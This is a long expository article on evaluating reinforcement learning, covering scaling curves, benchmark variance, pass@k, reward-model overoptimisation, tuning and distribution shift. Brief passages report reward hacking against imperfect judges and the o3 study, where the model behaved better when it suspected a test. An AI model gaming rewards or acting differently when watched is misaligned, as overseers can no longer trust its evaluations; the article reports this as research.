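The test prompts may differ from the training prompts, or the reward may be an imperfect measure of quality. To separate these, write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_Q$ for the average true quality on the same scale. Then

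$$J_R(p; D_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(p; D_{\text{test}}) = [\,J_R(p; D_{\text{train}}) - J_R(p; D_{\text{test}})\,] + [\,J_R(p; D_{\text{test}}) - J_Q(p; D_{\text{test}})\,].$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, and the second is the reward's error on the test prompts. Suppose a reward model gives a language model's summaries an average of 0.90 on training prompts and 0.80 on test prompts, while expert readers give the test summaries 0.65. Of the total difference of 0.25, 0.10 comes from the change of prompts and 0.15 from the reward model scoring the test summaries too high. More varied training prompts might reduce the first part but would not correct the second. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the second part is zero.

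### Fitting and extrapolating a held-out curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held out 1,000 at random. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. With 16,000 responses, the random choice of tokens adds a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points, so the curve is smooth enough to fit a formula:

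$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ is the initial pass rate, and $A$ is the pass rate the curve approaches. The model has made half of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued training to 100,000. The later measurements closely followed the prediction. They also found that some methods that led at first ended up behind, so the current height of a curve is not enough to choose between methods. Three runs with identical settings gave values of $A$ within about 0.02 of their average, and the researchers use this as their margin of error. Three runs are a small sample for estimating that margin, but some effects were much larger than 0.02. For example, calculating the network's last layer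 with higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one, in which the pass rate grows in proportion to the logarithm of computation. Both fit the observed part of the curves almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to twice the observed computation, but they varied more in coding and planning.

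However, extrapolating a curve to double the compute is a weak test of it. Suppose that $R_0 = 0.30$, $A = 0.60$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 GPU-hours. The first formula gives 0.45 at 4,000 hours and 0.50 at 8,000. At 16,000 hours, it gives 0.54, while a logarithmic curve through those two points gives 0.55, a difference smaller than the margin of error. At 64,000 hours, the first formula gives 0.58 and the logarithmic curve gives 0.65.

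These held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, the held-out curve kept rising while accuracy on other benchmarks stalled early. Larger batches avoided this. A held-out curve like this therefore can't replace testing on other kinds of prompts, even though held-out and benchmark accuracy usually rose together in their experiments.

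### Benchmarks with 30 questions

Other benchmarks are often small. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest variation on the small benchmarks. Running the same evaluation on different computers changed one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 percentage points.

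They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for benchmarks of this size, and used ten to re-test published models. The table shows how much some of these models improved over the model their reinforcement learning started from.

| Model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
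| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

With a standard deviation of 5 points and ten seeds per model, the standard error of a gain is about 2 points, so Open-RS1's apparent gain is indistinguishable from zero, although its developers reported a strong improvement.

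Lower scores on the 2025 problems, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting, don't establish it on their own, because those problems were also harder for models without reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 Math 7B dropped from 20.7% to 8.7%. The gains are better evidence of overfitting, since LIMR improved by 10 points on the older problems and not at all on the newer ones, which suggests that its training or its developers' choices suited the 2024 set. But all ten seeds use the same 30 problems, so they don't measure how much a gain depends on which problems were in the competition. The models were also small and date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning achieves in larger, later models.

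Later evaluations show similar variation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's scores on another competition ranged from 20.4% to 27.1% across three seeds, even though each score averaged eight responses per problem. Its average over four competitions stayed between 34.0% and 35.3%. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 may differ.

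Such variation does not always occur. *DERELAB* (2026) generates questions about rules with exceptions and reports results for eight models on 20 random draws of questions. More than 94% of the variation in accuracy was common to all the draws, and the choice of draw made no significant difference to any model's accuracy.

Repeating an evaluation does not show how much a second training run would differ from the first. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more between three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed than it did with any change to the data or method. The language and length of the model's written reasoning barely changed between those runs, so stable curves for these would not have been evidence of stable accuracy.

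### Better odds or new abilities

A rising pass rate may mean the model can solve new kinds of problem, or only that it finds familiar solutions more often. Researchers distinguish the two using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses to a prompt is correct.

Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and solves each of the others in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.51, but its pass@128 is 0.96. If training increases the 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises to 0.80, while pass@128 rises only to 1.00. Most of the improvement in pass@1 comes from problems the model could already solve with enough attempts.

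Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied this with artificial word problems whose difficulty depends on the number of arithmetic operations. They first trained a small model to predict the text of solved problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to copies of it, using problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A test response counted as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning steps were right.

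On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model trained on. On harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when the training problems are just beyond those it has mastered. The mean reward would probably start highest when training on the easiest problems, even though training on harder ones does more to extend the model's abilities.

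The text a model was trained on before reinforcement learning also matters. In another experiment, half of the reinforcement learning problems used a kind of story that was rare or absent in that earlier text. When such stories made up 0.1% or less of the text, the model failed to transfer its skills to them. A share of 1% was enough for transfer, even to problems with 20 operations. A model can therefore fail on a kind of level that is common throughout reinforcement learning because that kind was too rare in the earlier text.

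Clay and colleagues measured the initial success rate directly in a simpler task, in which the model earned a reward for producing a certain film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of responses before training and 99.9% afterwards, but its curve stayed flat for about the first 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%, and Qwen3-8B started and ended at zero. The early curves may look alike, so it helps to measure the initial rate before deciding whether to wait for a rise. This takes many responses, because at a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no successes.

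### Filtered prompts

Many algorithms sample several responses to each prompt and compare each response's reward with the average for that prompt. If all the rewards are equal, the comparison provides no learning signal. With 16 responses and a pass rate of $q$, this happens with probability $q^{16} + (1-q)^{16}$, or 19% of the time at $q = 0.9$ and 85% at $q = 0.99$.

Developers therefore often filter out prompts that the model always or never solves. Khatri and colleagues tested one filter that ignores such prompts in the current batch and another that permanently removes a prompt once its pass rate reaches 0.9. Both filters raised the level that the held-out curve approached.

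But filtering changes the training distribution as the model learns. Suppose there are 100 prompts. At first, the model always solves 40, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 40. Later, it always solves 60, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 20. The table shows the mean reward if the training log includes only the prompts that remain after filtering.

| Prompts in the log | Earlier | Later |
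|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Without those always solved | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Without those never solved | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Without either | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the developer starts removing solved prompts at the earlier moment, the curve drops from 0.50 to 0.17 even though the model hasn't changed. If the developer removes both kinds throughout, the curve stays flat even though the model has improved by 20 percentage points, as with the mouse whose mazes grew as it learned.

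Permanently removing easy prompts can also hide forgetting. Khatri and colleagues adopted this method because prompts that become easy usually stay easy, but developers can't check this from the training log once those prompts are gone. A fixed, unfiltered set of held-out prompts avoids both problems, as long as the developer evaluates every checkpoint on all of it.

### When the reward is an imperfect measure

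The classic experiment on this problem is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" standard. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against these. The smaller model's score, the *proxy*, kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. During reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

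$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The formula puts the best policy at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, but the proxy curve gives no sign of when training has passed that point.

In a recent example, Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single AIME problem, giving partial credit for five intermediate results because the model too rarely reached the final answer. The unmodified model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer counted. They also tested a copy first trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but none of its 128 final test responses was correct, so the reward was a misleading guide to this copy's success even though it had been useful for the unmodified model.

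When no program can check the response, the reward often comes from another language model. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions. Each prompt came with a *rubric*, a list of about seven criteria written by experts. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the resulting score between 0 and 1. They trained for 50 steps, or five passes through 321 prompts, and evaluated the model on 81 other prompts every five steps.

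The validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25 and then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The training score, which served as the reward, also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass to 0.698 in the fifth. In the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, the reward did not fall. Memorised prompts or an exploited judge would normally keep the training score high, so it seems more likely that the policy deteriorated.

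Rao and Callison-Burch caution against treating the peak as a confirmed improvement. They chose step 25 after seeing ten checkpoints, using the same prompts that produced its score, which favours a lucky checkpoint. When they generated new responses to these prompts and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. We can't tell whether the new responses or the new judge caused the difference. The average also doesn't show that style and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

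Testing a judge before training can reveal which errors a model might exploit. On a separate set of 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash rated responses 0.17 higher on average than the reference labels, which came from another language model. It recognised only 2 of the 14 responses labelled too long. A model trained on this judge's scores would lose little reward by padding its answers.

A model may also recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 against covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test, and they found that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking.

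### Rewards that contain no information

Benchmark accuracy can rise even when the reward is unrelated to the response. Earlier researchers had observed this with Qwen models, and Clay and colleagues investigated when it happens. They gave every response a random reward between 0 and 1, so the mean reward stays near 0.5 whatever the model learns.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics benchmarks when trained on 100 mathematics prompts. When trained on 10,000 varied prompts from chatbot users, it barely improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other. Clay and colleagues suggest that the model's most probable responses appear most often and so receive the most chance reinforcement. On a narrow set of prompts, this can strengthen response patterns that are already mostly correct.

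The same treatment harmed OLMo 3, a model without Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics. After about 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 dropped from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics, but lost only two or three points on general knowledge and instruction following. With 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores collapsed on all three benchmarks.

The narrow and broad sets differed in size and repetition as well as variety, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. It does show that a rise in accuracy after training is weak evidence that the reward was informative. A control run with random rewards on the same prompts would show how much accuracy rises when the reward carries no information about quality.

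### Entropy and response length

OLMo 3's entropy rose sharply on the broad prompts as its scores collapsed, but fell slightly on the narrow prompts while its accuracy in mathematics collapsed. Qwen's entropy stayed low while its accuracy improved. Low entropy can therefore accompany either better or worse answers.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers an explanation for why entropy tends to fall. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and these lists are often similar even for unrelated texts. When a response earns a positive reward, one part of the update makes its tokens more likely, and because the lists are similar, it makes the same tokens more likely in other contexts too. The model probably favoured these tokens already, so its choices become more concentrated. The argument covers only one of the two parts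 of the update, but it suggests that entropy can fall somewhat even when nothing in particular is wrong with the reward.

Response length is also easy to misread. In the rubric experiment, average length fell from 1,158 tokens in the first pass to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth. A straight line fitted to all the batches shows no clear trend, even though length nearly doubled while the score declined. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even when the model had finished them. This may be because harder problems require longer responses, so shortening them might not improve accuracy.

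The length limit also affects the reward curve, because a response that is cut off may earn nothing even if its reasoning was correct. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but eventually reached a higher pass rate. A comparison early in training would have favoured the shorter limit.

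## How should learning curves be reported when training and test conditions differ?

The experimenter has to record how many settings they tried and whether they used the test levels to choose the agent, because readers can't tell either from a finished graph. They should also make some decisions before training, because afterwards it is tempting to make whichever choice gives the better result.

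### A reporting procedure

The following steps combine advice from several of the studies above, none of which prescribes the whole list.

1. Describe the training and test distributions: the generator, the range of every setting, the combinations that occur in training, and the share of each known kind of level.
2. Before the first run, write down the hypothesis, the length of training and the rule for the final score, such as "share of mazes solved by the last checkpoint".
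3. Divide the levels into three sets, for training, for tuning and for the final test.
4. Plot the training and test curves on the same axes, using evaluations of the same checkpoints.
5. Add a curve for each known kind of rare level.
6. Report the number of runs, the number of episodes per evaluation, any smoothing, and what the shaded band means.
7. Publish the return of every run at every checkpoint, including runs that failed.

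The description in step 1 should include the time limit, because it can change the results a great deal. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the agent loses one point for every time step. With a limit of 200 steps, no episode can score below −200. Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps for one algorithm, and the algorithm looked better and more consistent under the shorter limits.

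Step 2 guards against HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). An experimenter who keeps changing the task or the performance measure will usually find a setup where the new algorithm wins eventually, even if it is no better than the old one.

Step 4 can undermine step 3 if the experimenter watches the test curve during training and stops when it peaks, because the test levels then become tuning levels. It is safer to save the checkpoints and draw the test curve only after all the settings are final.

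Step 7 lets readers calculate a different summary if they disagree with the paper's. The Open RL Benchmark archive shows that this is feasible even for thousands of runs.

### Tuning without the test levels

Most algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that a person chooses before training. Experimenters usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best. As with checkpoints, that score is partly due to luck.

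A common remedy is to train new agents with the winning combination and report only their scores. Patterson and colleagues call this two-stage approach a reasonable place to start. Using new seeds removes the effect of lucky first runs, but scores can still be inflated if the same 200 mazes are used for both tuning and testing. The winning combination may happen to suit those mazes, and the new agents would benefit from that too. The final test therefore needs mazes that were not used in tuning.

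The experimenter also has to choose which distribution to draw the tuning levels from. Tuning on the training distribution may favour settings that do badly after the change. Tuning on the test distribution avoids this, but the final score then applies to a change the experimenter knew about in advance. The report should name the distribution used for tuning.

Two-stage tuning can also create false confidence. A hundred new runs give a precise score for the chosen combination, which may not be the best one. Repeating the whole search would show how much the result varies, but 100 repetitions with 50 combinations and ten runs each would take 50,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest doing the 500 runs once and then resampling them many times. For each resample, the experimenter draws ten runs with replacement from each combination's results and records the highest average. The spread of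 these maxima indicates how uncertain the tuned score is.

If nothing resembling the test conditions is available for tuning, the experimenter can tune on some tasks and test on others. The original advice for the Atari benchmark, for example, was to tune on five games. Patterson and colleagues also sketch a form of cross-validation that holds out each task in turn for testing and tunes on the rest, but they know of no study that has tried it.

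The choice of tuning tasks can affect the conclusion. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates 10,000 experiments that tune on two randomly chosen tasks out of six. Their conclusions varied widely even with 100 seeds for tuning, and varied more with three seeds. Tuning on four tasks required so many seeds that it saved no computation.

### Fair baselines

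Researchers know their own algorithm better than they know competing ones, and have usually spent months improving it. Patterson and colleagues call this designer bias and demonstrate it in a game where the agent lands a spacecraft. A simple new algorithm, "DeepQ", seemed much better than a freely available DQN with default settings. After they tuned DQN for the game, it improved greatly and DeepQ's apparent advantage disappeared.

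They recommend trying the same number of hyperparameter combinations for every algorithm. If an algorithm with one hyperparameter gets six values, an algorithm with two might get three values of one and two of the other. Choosing tasks on which the baseline's developers reported good results also helps, since they had a strong incentive to tune it well. A random agent and an agent with extra information are useful reference points.

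Patterson and colleagues also tried to reproduce the published comparison of SAC and DDPG on the simulated cheetah, using 30 runs instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average was lower than published and its runs varied more. The average matched only after they added 10,000 random steps at the start of training, which are in the published code but not in the paper. Picking the best five of their 30 seeds brought the variation closer to the original. This doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds, because any five runs may agree by chance.

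The ranking also changed. When neither algorithm had the random steps, tuned DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. These results come from one task, but they show how much an untuned baseline can affect a published comparison.

### Counting the effort of tuning

Even a fair hyperparameter search measures only how well an algorithm can perform after tuning. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, object that this ignores how hard it was to find the settings. In their extreme example, an algorithm treats every weight of the policy as a hyperparameter, so the search could find a perfect policy without the algorithm learning anything, and the algorithm would still get the credit.

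They require a *complete* definition of each algorithm, meaning that the algorithm can run on a new task without a person choosing any settings. It may adjust its settings as it learns or draw them at random from a stated range. Every trial counts toward the average, so an algorithm that works with only a few combinations of settings will often fail and get a low average.

To combine tasks, Jordan and colleagues convert each score into a *performance percentile*, the share of a reference algorithm's trials that scored no higher. If the reference algorithm scores at most 0.80 in 60% of its trials and at most 0.90 in 95%, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the percentile from 0.60 to 0.95. The overall score of algorithm $i$ is

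$$y_i = \sum_{j,k} q_{j,k}\,\mathbb{E}[\,F_{k,j}(X_{i,j})\,],$$

where $X_{i,j}$ is its score on task $j$, $F_{k,j}$ converts that score into a percentile of algorithm $k$, and $q_{j,k}$ are weights that add up to 1.

The weights come from the solution to an imaginary game between two players. One picks an algorithm to get a high score, and the other picks the task and reference algorithm to keep the score low. With these weights, an algorithm gains little from doing well on a group of nearly identical tasks.

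Jordan and colleagues ran 11 algorithms on 15 simple tasks, with 10,000 trials per combination. All the algorithms came close to the best possible performance with good settings, and they differed mainly in how often they did so. Two methods that adjust their own learning rate, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, scored highest, at 0.46 and 0.44. The next scored 0.16 and PPO came last with 0.05, although the order of the bottom nine was statistically uncertain.

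PPO's result depends on the ranges the researchers drew its settings from, and narrower ranges around good values would have raised it. On tasks with continuous states, the algorithms also used simple linear models instead of neural networks. The result is therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned PPO, but the evaluation method suits a developer who has to train on a real machine and can't try 50 settings first. A developer with a fast simulator may reasonably care more about the tuned score, provided the report describes the search and how much training it took.

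### A change introduced after training

None of these methods measures how a trained agent performs if conditions change while it is in use. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) propose a protocol for measuring this in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*. They plot return against episodes after training because an average can hide a decline. An agent whose return falls steadily from 15 to 5 has the same average as one that always earns 10.

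When the experimenter can decide when the change happens, a treated group and a control group of the same trained agents play under normal conditions until time $T$. The experimenter then changes the conditions for the treated group only. The effect is the *difference-in-differences*,

$$\text{DiD} = (\bar X_{\text{treated}}^{\text{after}} - \bar X_{\text{treated}}^{\text{before}}) - (\bar X_{\text{control}}^{\text{after}} - \bar X_{\text{control}}^{\text{before}}),$$

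where each $\bar X$ is an average return. If the treated group drops from 18 to 11 while the control group drops from 18 to 17, the effect is −6. In a deterministic environment with the same seeds, both groups behave identically before the change, so their earlier averages cancel out and only the later ones matter. Fujimoto and colleagues use ten seeds and plot the raw returns, the difference at each episode and the cumulative difference.

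When the experimenter can't control the timing, they recommend forecasting the next 100 episodes from the returns so far. Their forecast for $h$ episodes ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the current smoothed return, $b_t$ its recent change per episode, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, makes the trend fade. If the return is 15 and falling by 0.2 per episode, the forecast for 100 episodes ahead is about 13.2 with $\phi = 0.9$, whereas a straight line would give −5. The fading trend avoids absurd forecasts, but it would be too optimistic if conditions kept getting worse.

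They draw a 99% prediction interval around the forecast, which is a range meant to contain future average returns. They use 99% because 95% intervals from this method tend to be too narrow. They call one algorithm significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap.

### Results on Atari and a power grid

Fujimoto and colleagues applied the protocol to pretrained PPO and A2C agents (A2C is a simpler relative of PPO) in nine Atari games. The change was an *adversarial attack*, which alters the image's pixels in the direction that most disturbs the network. Each agent played 100 games, and attacks on the treated group began at the 50th game. Each life counted as one episode.

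Stronger attacks generally did more damage, and returns fell far below normal at strengths of 0.5 or more. PPO mostly did as badly as A2C or worse, and it lost much more in Qbert and Space Invaders under the strongest attacks. In Asteroids and Road Runner, A2C showed no loss or a slight gain.

When attacks came at random, PPO's forecasts were higher than A2C's in all nine games, but their intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. The paper concludes that A2C is more robust to constant attacks, while PPO seems to recover when an attack stops.

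The comparison under constant attack depends partly on the measure of robustness. The protocol ranks algorithms by the cumulative change in return, which can favour an agent that had lower returns before the attack. An agent that falls from 20 to 12 loses 8 per episode, while one that falls from 8 to 5 loses only 3, although the first still earns more than twice as much. PPO had higher benchmark scores than A2C in every Atari game without attacks, so reports should give the returns under attack as well as the losses.

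In the other experiment, five PPO agents control buildings on a shared power grid and have to keep its voltage within limits. Fujimoto and colleagues replaced some of them with agents from another trained group. One or two replacements had little effect, but three caused a large drop in performance. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one caused an even larger drop.

The ten seeds don't seem to cover differences between training runs. The Atari agents came from a public collection, and the paper lists one training seed for each group of power-grid agents. Other agents trained by the same algorithms might therefore respond differently. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't account for environments with random events, where the two groups would no longer match exactly before the change. The protocol also tests only the changes the experimenter thought to apply.

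### Significance tests or intervals

Colas and colleagues rely on significance tests, which limit the rate of false alarms and help researchers plan the number of runs. Patterson and colleagues prefer intervals because a test with enough runs will detect even a negligible difference, while an interval also shows how large the difference is. They add that people often mistake the p-value for the chance that the finding is wrong, and they cite simulations suggesting that a result with p = 0.05 may be wrong up to 26% of the time.

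Comparing two intervals by eye is a poor substitute for a test. Suppose method A solves 80% of the mazes, plus or minus 5 points, and method B solves 72%, plus or minus 5. The intervals overlap between 75% and 77%, but if the runs are independent, the interval for the difference is 8 points plus or minus about 7, which excludes zero. Fujimoto and colleagues' rule that intervals must not overlap is therefore strict and may miss real differences between PPO and A2C.

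Patterson and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for the difference in performance between two methods. This largely settles the dispute between intervals and significance tests, since an interval that excludes zero corresponds to a significant test. The interval can be narrower if both methods train on the same mazes in the same order, because the difficulty of the mazes then affects both. This requires separate seeds for the agent and the environment. With one shared seed, a larger network uses more random numbers to set its initial weights, so the two agents get different mazes.

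When there are several comparisons, each one needs a stricter standard. With five, the simplest correction is to use 99% intervals instead of 95%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

### Mean or trimmed mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. Patterson and colleagues object that exceptional runs may be an important property of the algorithm. They found rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In a task with a cliff, for example, a few agents learned to jump off it immediately. On another task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, and it took about 30 runs to estimate the mean accurately.

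The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Patterson and colleagues accept the IQM for collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games could distort the average, and they report that its proposers intended it for this purpose. For a single task, the mean and the share of failed runs are more informative. Trimming is also riskier when conditions may change, because the lowest scores it discards may come from levels that are about to become common.

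### Many runs or many tasks

Ten runs on each of five tasks give 50 scores for the overall average but only ten for each task, which may be enough for a claim about the five tasks as a group but not about any one of them. Tanaka and Mahmood warn that many studies neglect variation within a task because they emphasize overall averages.

*Position* (2024) argues that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each algorithm on each task. It recommends designing experiments to explain an algorithm's behaviour instead of ranking it. Moving the coin in CoinRun was such an experiment, and it revealed more about the agents than a small difference in their scores would have.

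Jordan and colleagues also ask for between 1,000 and 10,000 trials per combination. They repeated a smaller version of their evaluation 1,000 times to check how often different 95% intervals were wrong. Bootstrap intervals were wrong 11% of the time with ten trials per combination and 6% with 1,000. Their own conservative intervals were never wrong, but they detected no differences with 1,000 trials. Running this many trials is realistic for small tasks but not for most work with large networks.

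If researchers lack the resources for a proper experiment, Patterson and colleagues advise them to choose a smaller question instead of doing fewer runs. For a claim about changed conditions, that could mean using one task with many runs and testing thoroughly on each kind of level. More tasks would help only if the claim is about tasks in general.

### What recent papers do

Recent papers provide examples of current practice but no systematic count of how common each practice is. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *RL-IF* (2026), authors should explain what their error bars measure and how they calculated them. *RL-IF* uses at least three seeds and reports standard errors. With three runs and normally distributed scores, a band of one standard error on each side of the mean is only a 58% confidence interval.

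*CIG* (2026) uses five seeds and reports the IQM with a stratified bootstrap, which it calls the "community accepted way". *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten seeds and 99% intervals based on the normal distribution. The t distribution would be more appropriate for so few runs, and these intervals give about 97% confidence. Tomilin and colleagues use up to 20 seeds, and Echevarrieta and colleagues use 30.

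These papers all report how many runs they used, and most explain their intervals. But Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

Language models also require many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between training runs. With the usual two-sided test, detecting a true gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The paper says almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, which is plausible given the cost, but it offers no survey to support this.

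### A worked example

Suppose we compare two ways of training the mouse. Method A draws mazes at random from the training distribution, and method B selects mazes where the mouse seems to do worse than it could. The mouse can reach the cheese in every maze. The first table describes this invented experiment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training distribution | 99% of mazes with cheese in the corner, 1% with cheese elsewhere |
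| Test distribution | Same generators, 98% and 2% |
| Tuning | 12 combinations of settings per method, 5 runs each, on 1,000 separate mazes of each kind |
| Final test | 2,000 other mazes of each kind, not used for any choice |
| Final score | Share of mazes in which the last checkpoint finds the cheese |
| Runs | 20 new runs per method, with no exclusions |
| Curves | Training, test, common and rare mazes, from saved checkpoints after tuning |
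| Intervals | 95% confidence intervals for the mean over runs, from the t distribution |
| Data | Seeds, mazes and results of every run and checkpoint in a public archive |

The second table gives the results, with intervals in brackets. The average for each of the two distributions weights the results on common and rare mazes by their stated shares.

| Result | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
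| Average, training distribution | 0.943 | 0.919 |
| Average, test distribution | 0.935 (0.930 to 0.940) | 0.918 (0.912 to 0.923) |
| Generalisation gap | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Common mazes | 0.95 (0.945 to 0.955) | 0.92 (0.915 to 0.925) |
| Rare mazes | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.25) | 0.80 (0.68 to 0.92) |
| Rare mazes: goes to the empty corner instead | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Runs that solve fewer than half of the rare mazes | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

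Method A has the higher average on both distributions, and the two methods' intervals for the test average don't overlap. But on rare mazes, A solves only 20%, while method B solves 80%, and A usually goes to the empty corner. Readers who saw only the overall curves would choose A without knowing about this failure.

The better choice depends on how common the rare mazes will be. Method B loses 0.03 in every common maze and gains 0.60 in every rare one, so the two methods are equal when the share of rare mazes is

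$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.60} \approx 4.8\%.$$

Below that share, A finds the cheese more often, and above it B does. At the stated 2%, A is ahead by 0.017. If half the mazes were the rare kind, B would be ahead by 0.285.

Method B is also inconsistent on rare mazes. Its average is 0.80, but eighteen of its agents solve about 88% of these mazes and the other two solve about 8%. A developer who trains a single agent with B should therefore test that agent on rare mazes before using it.
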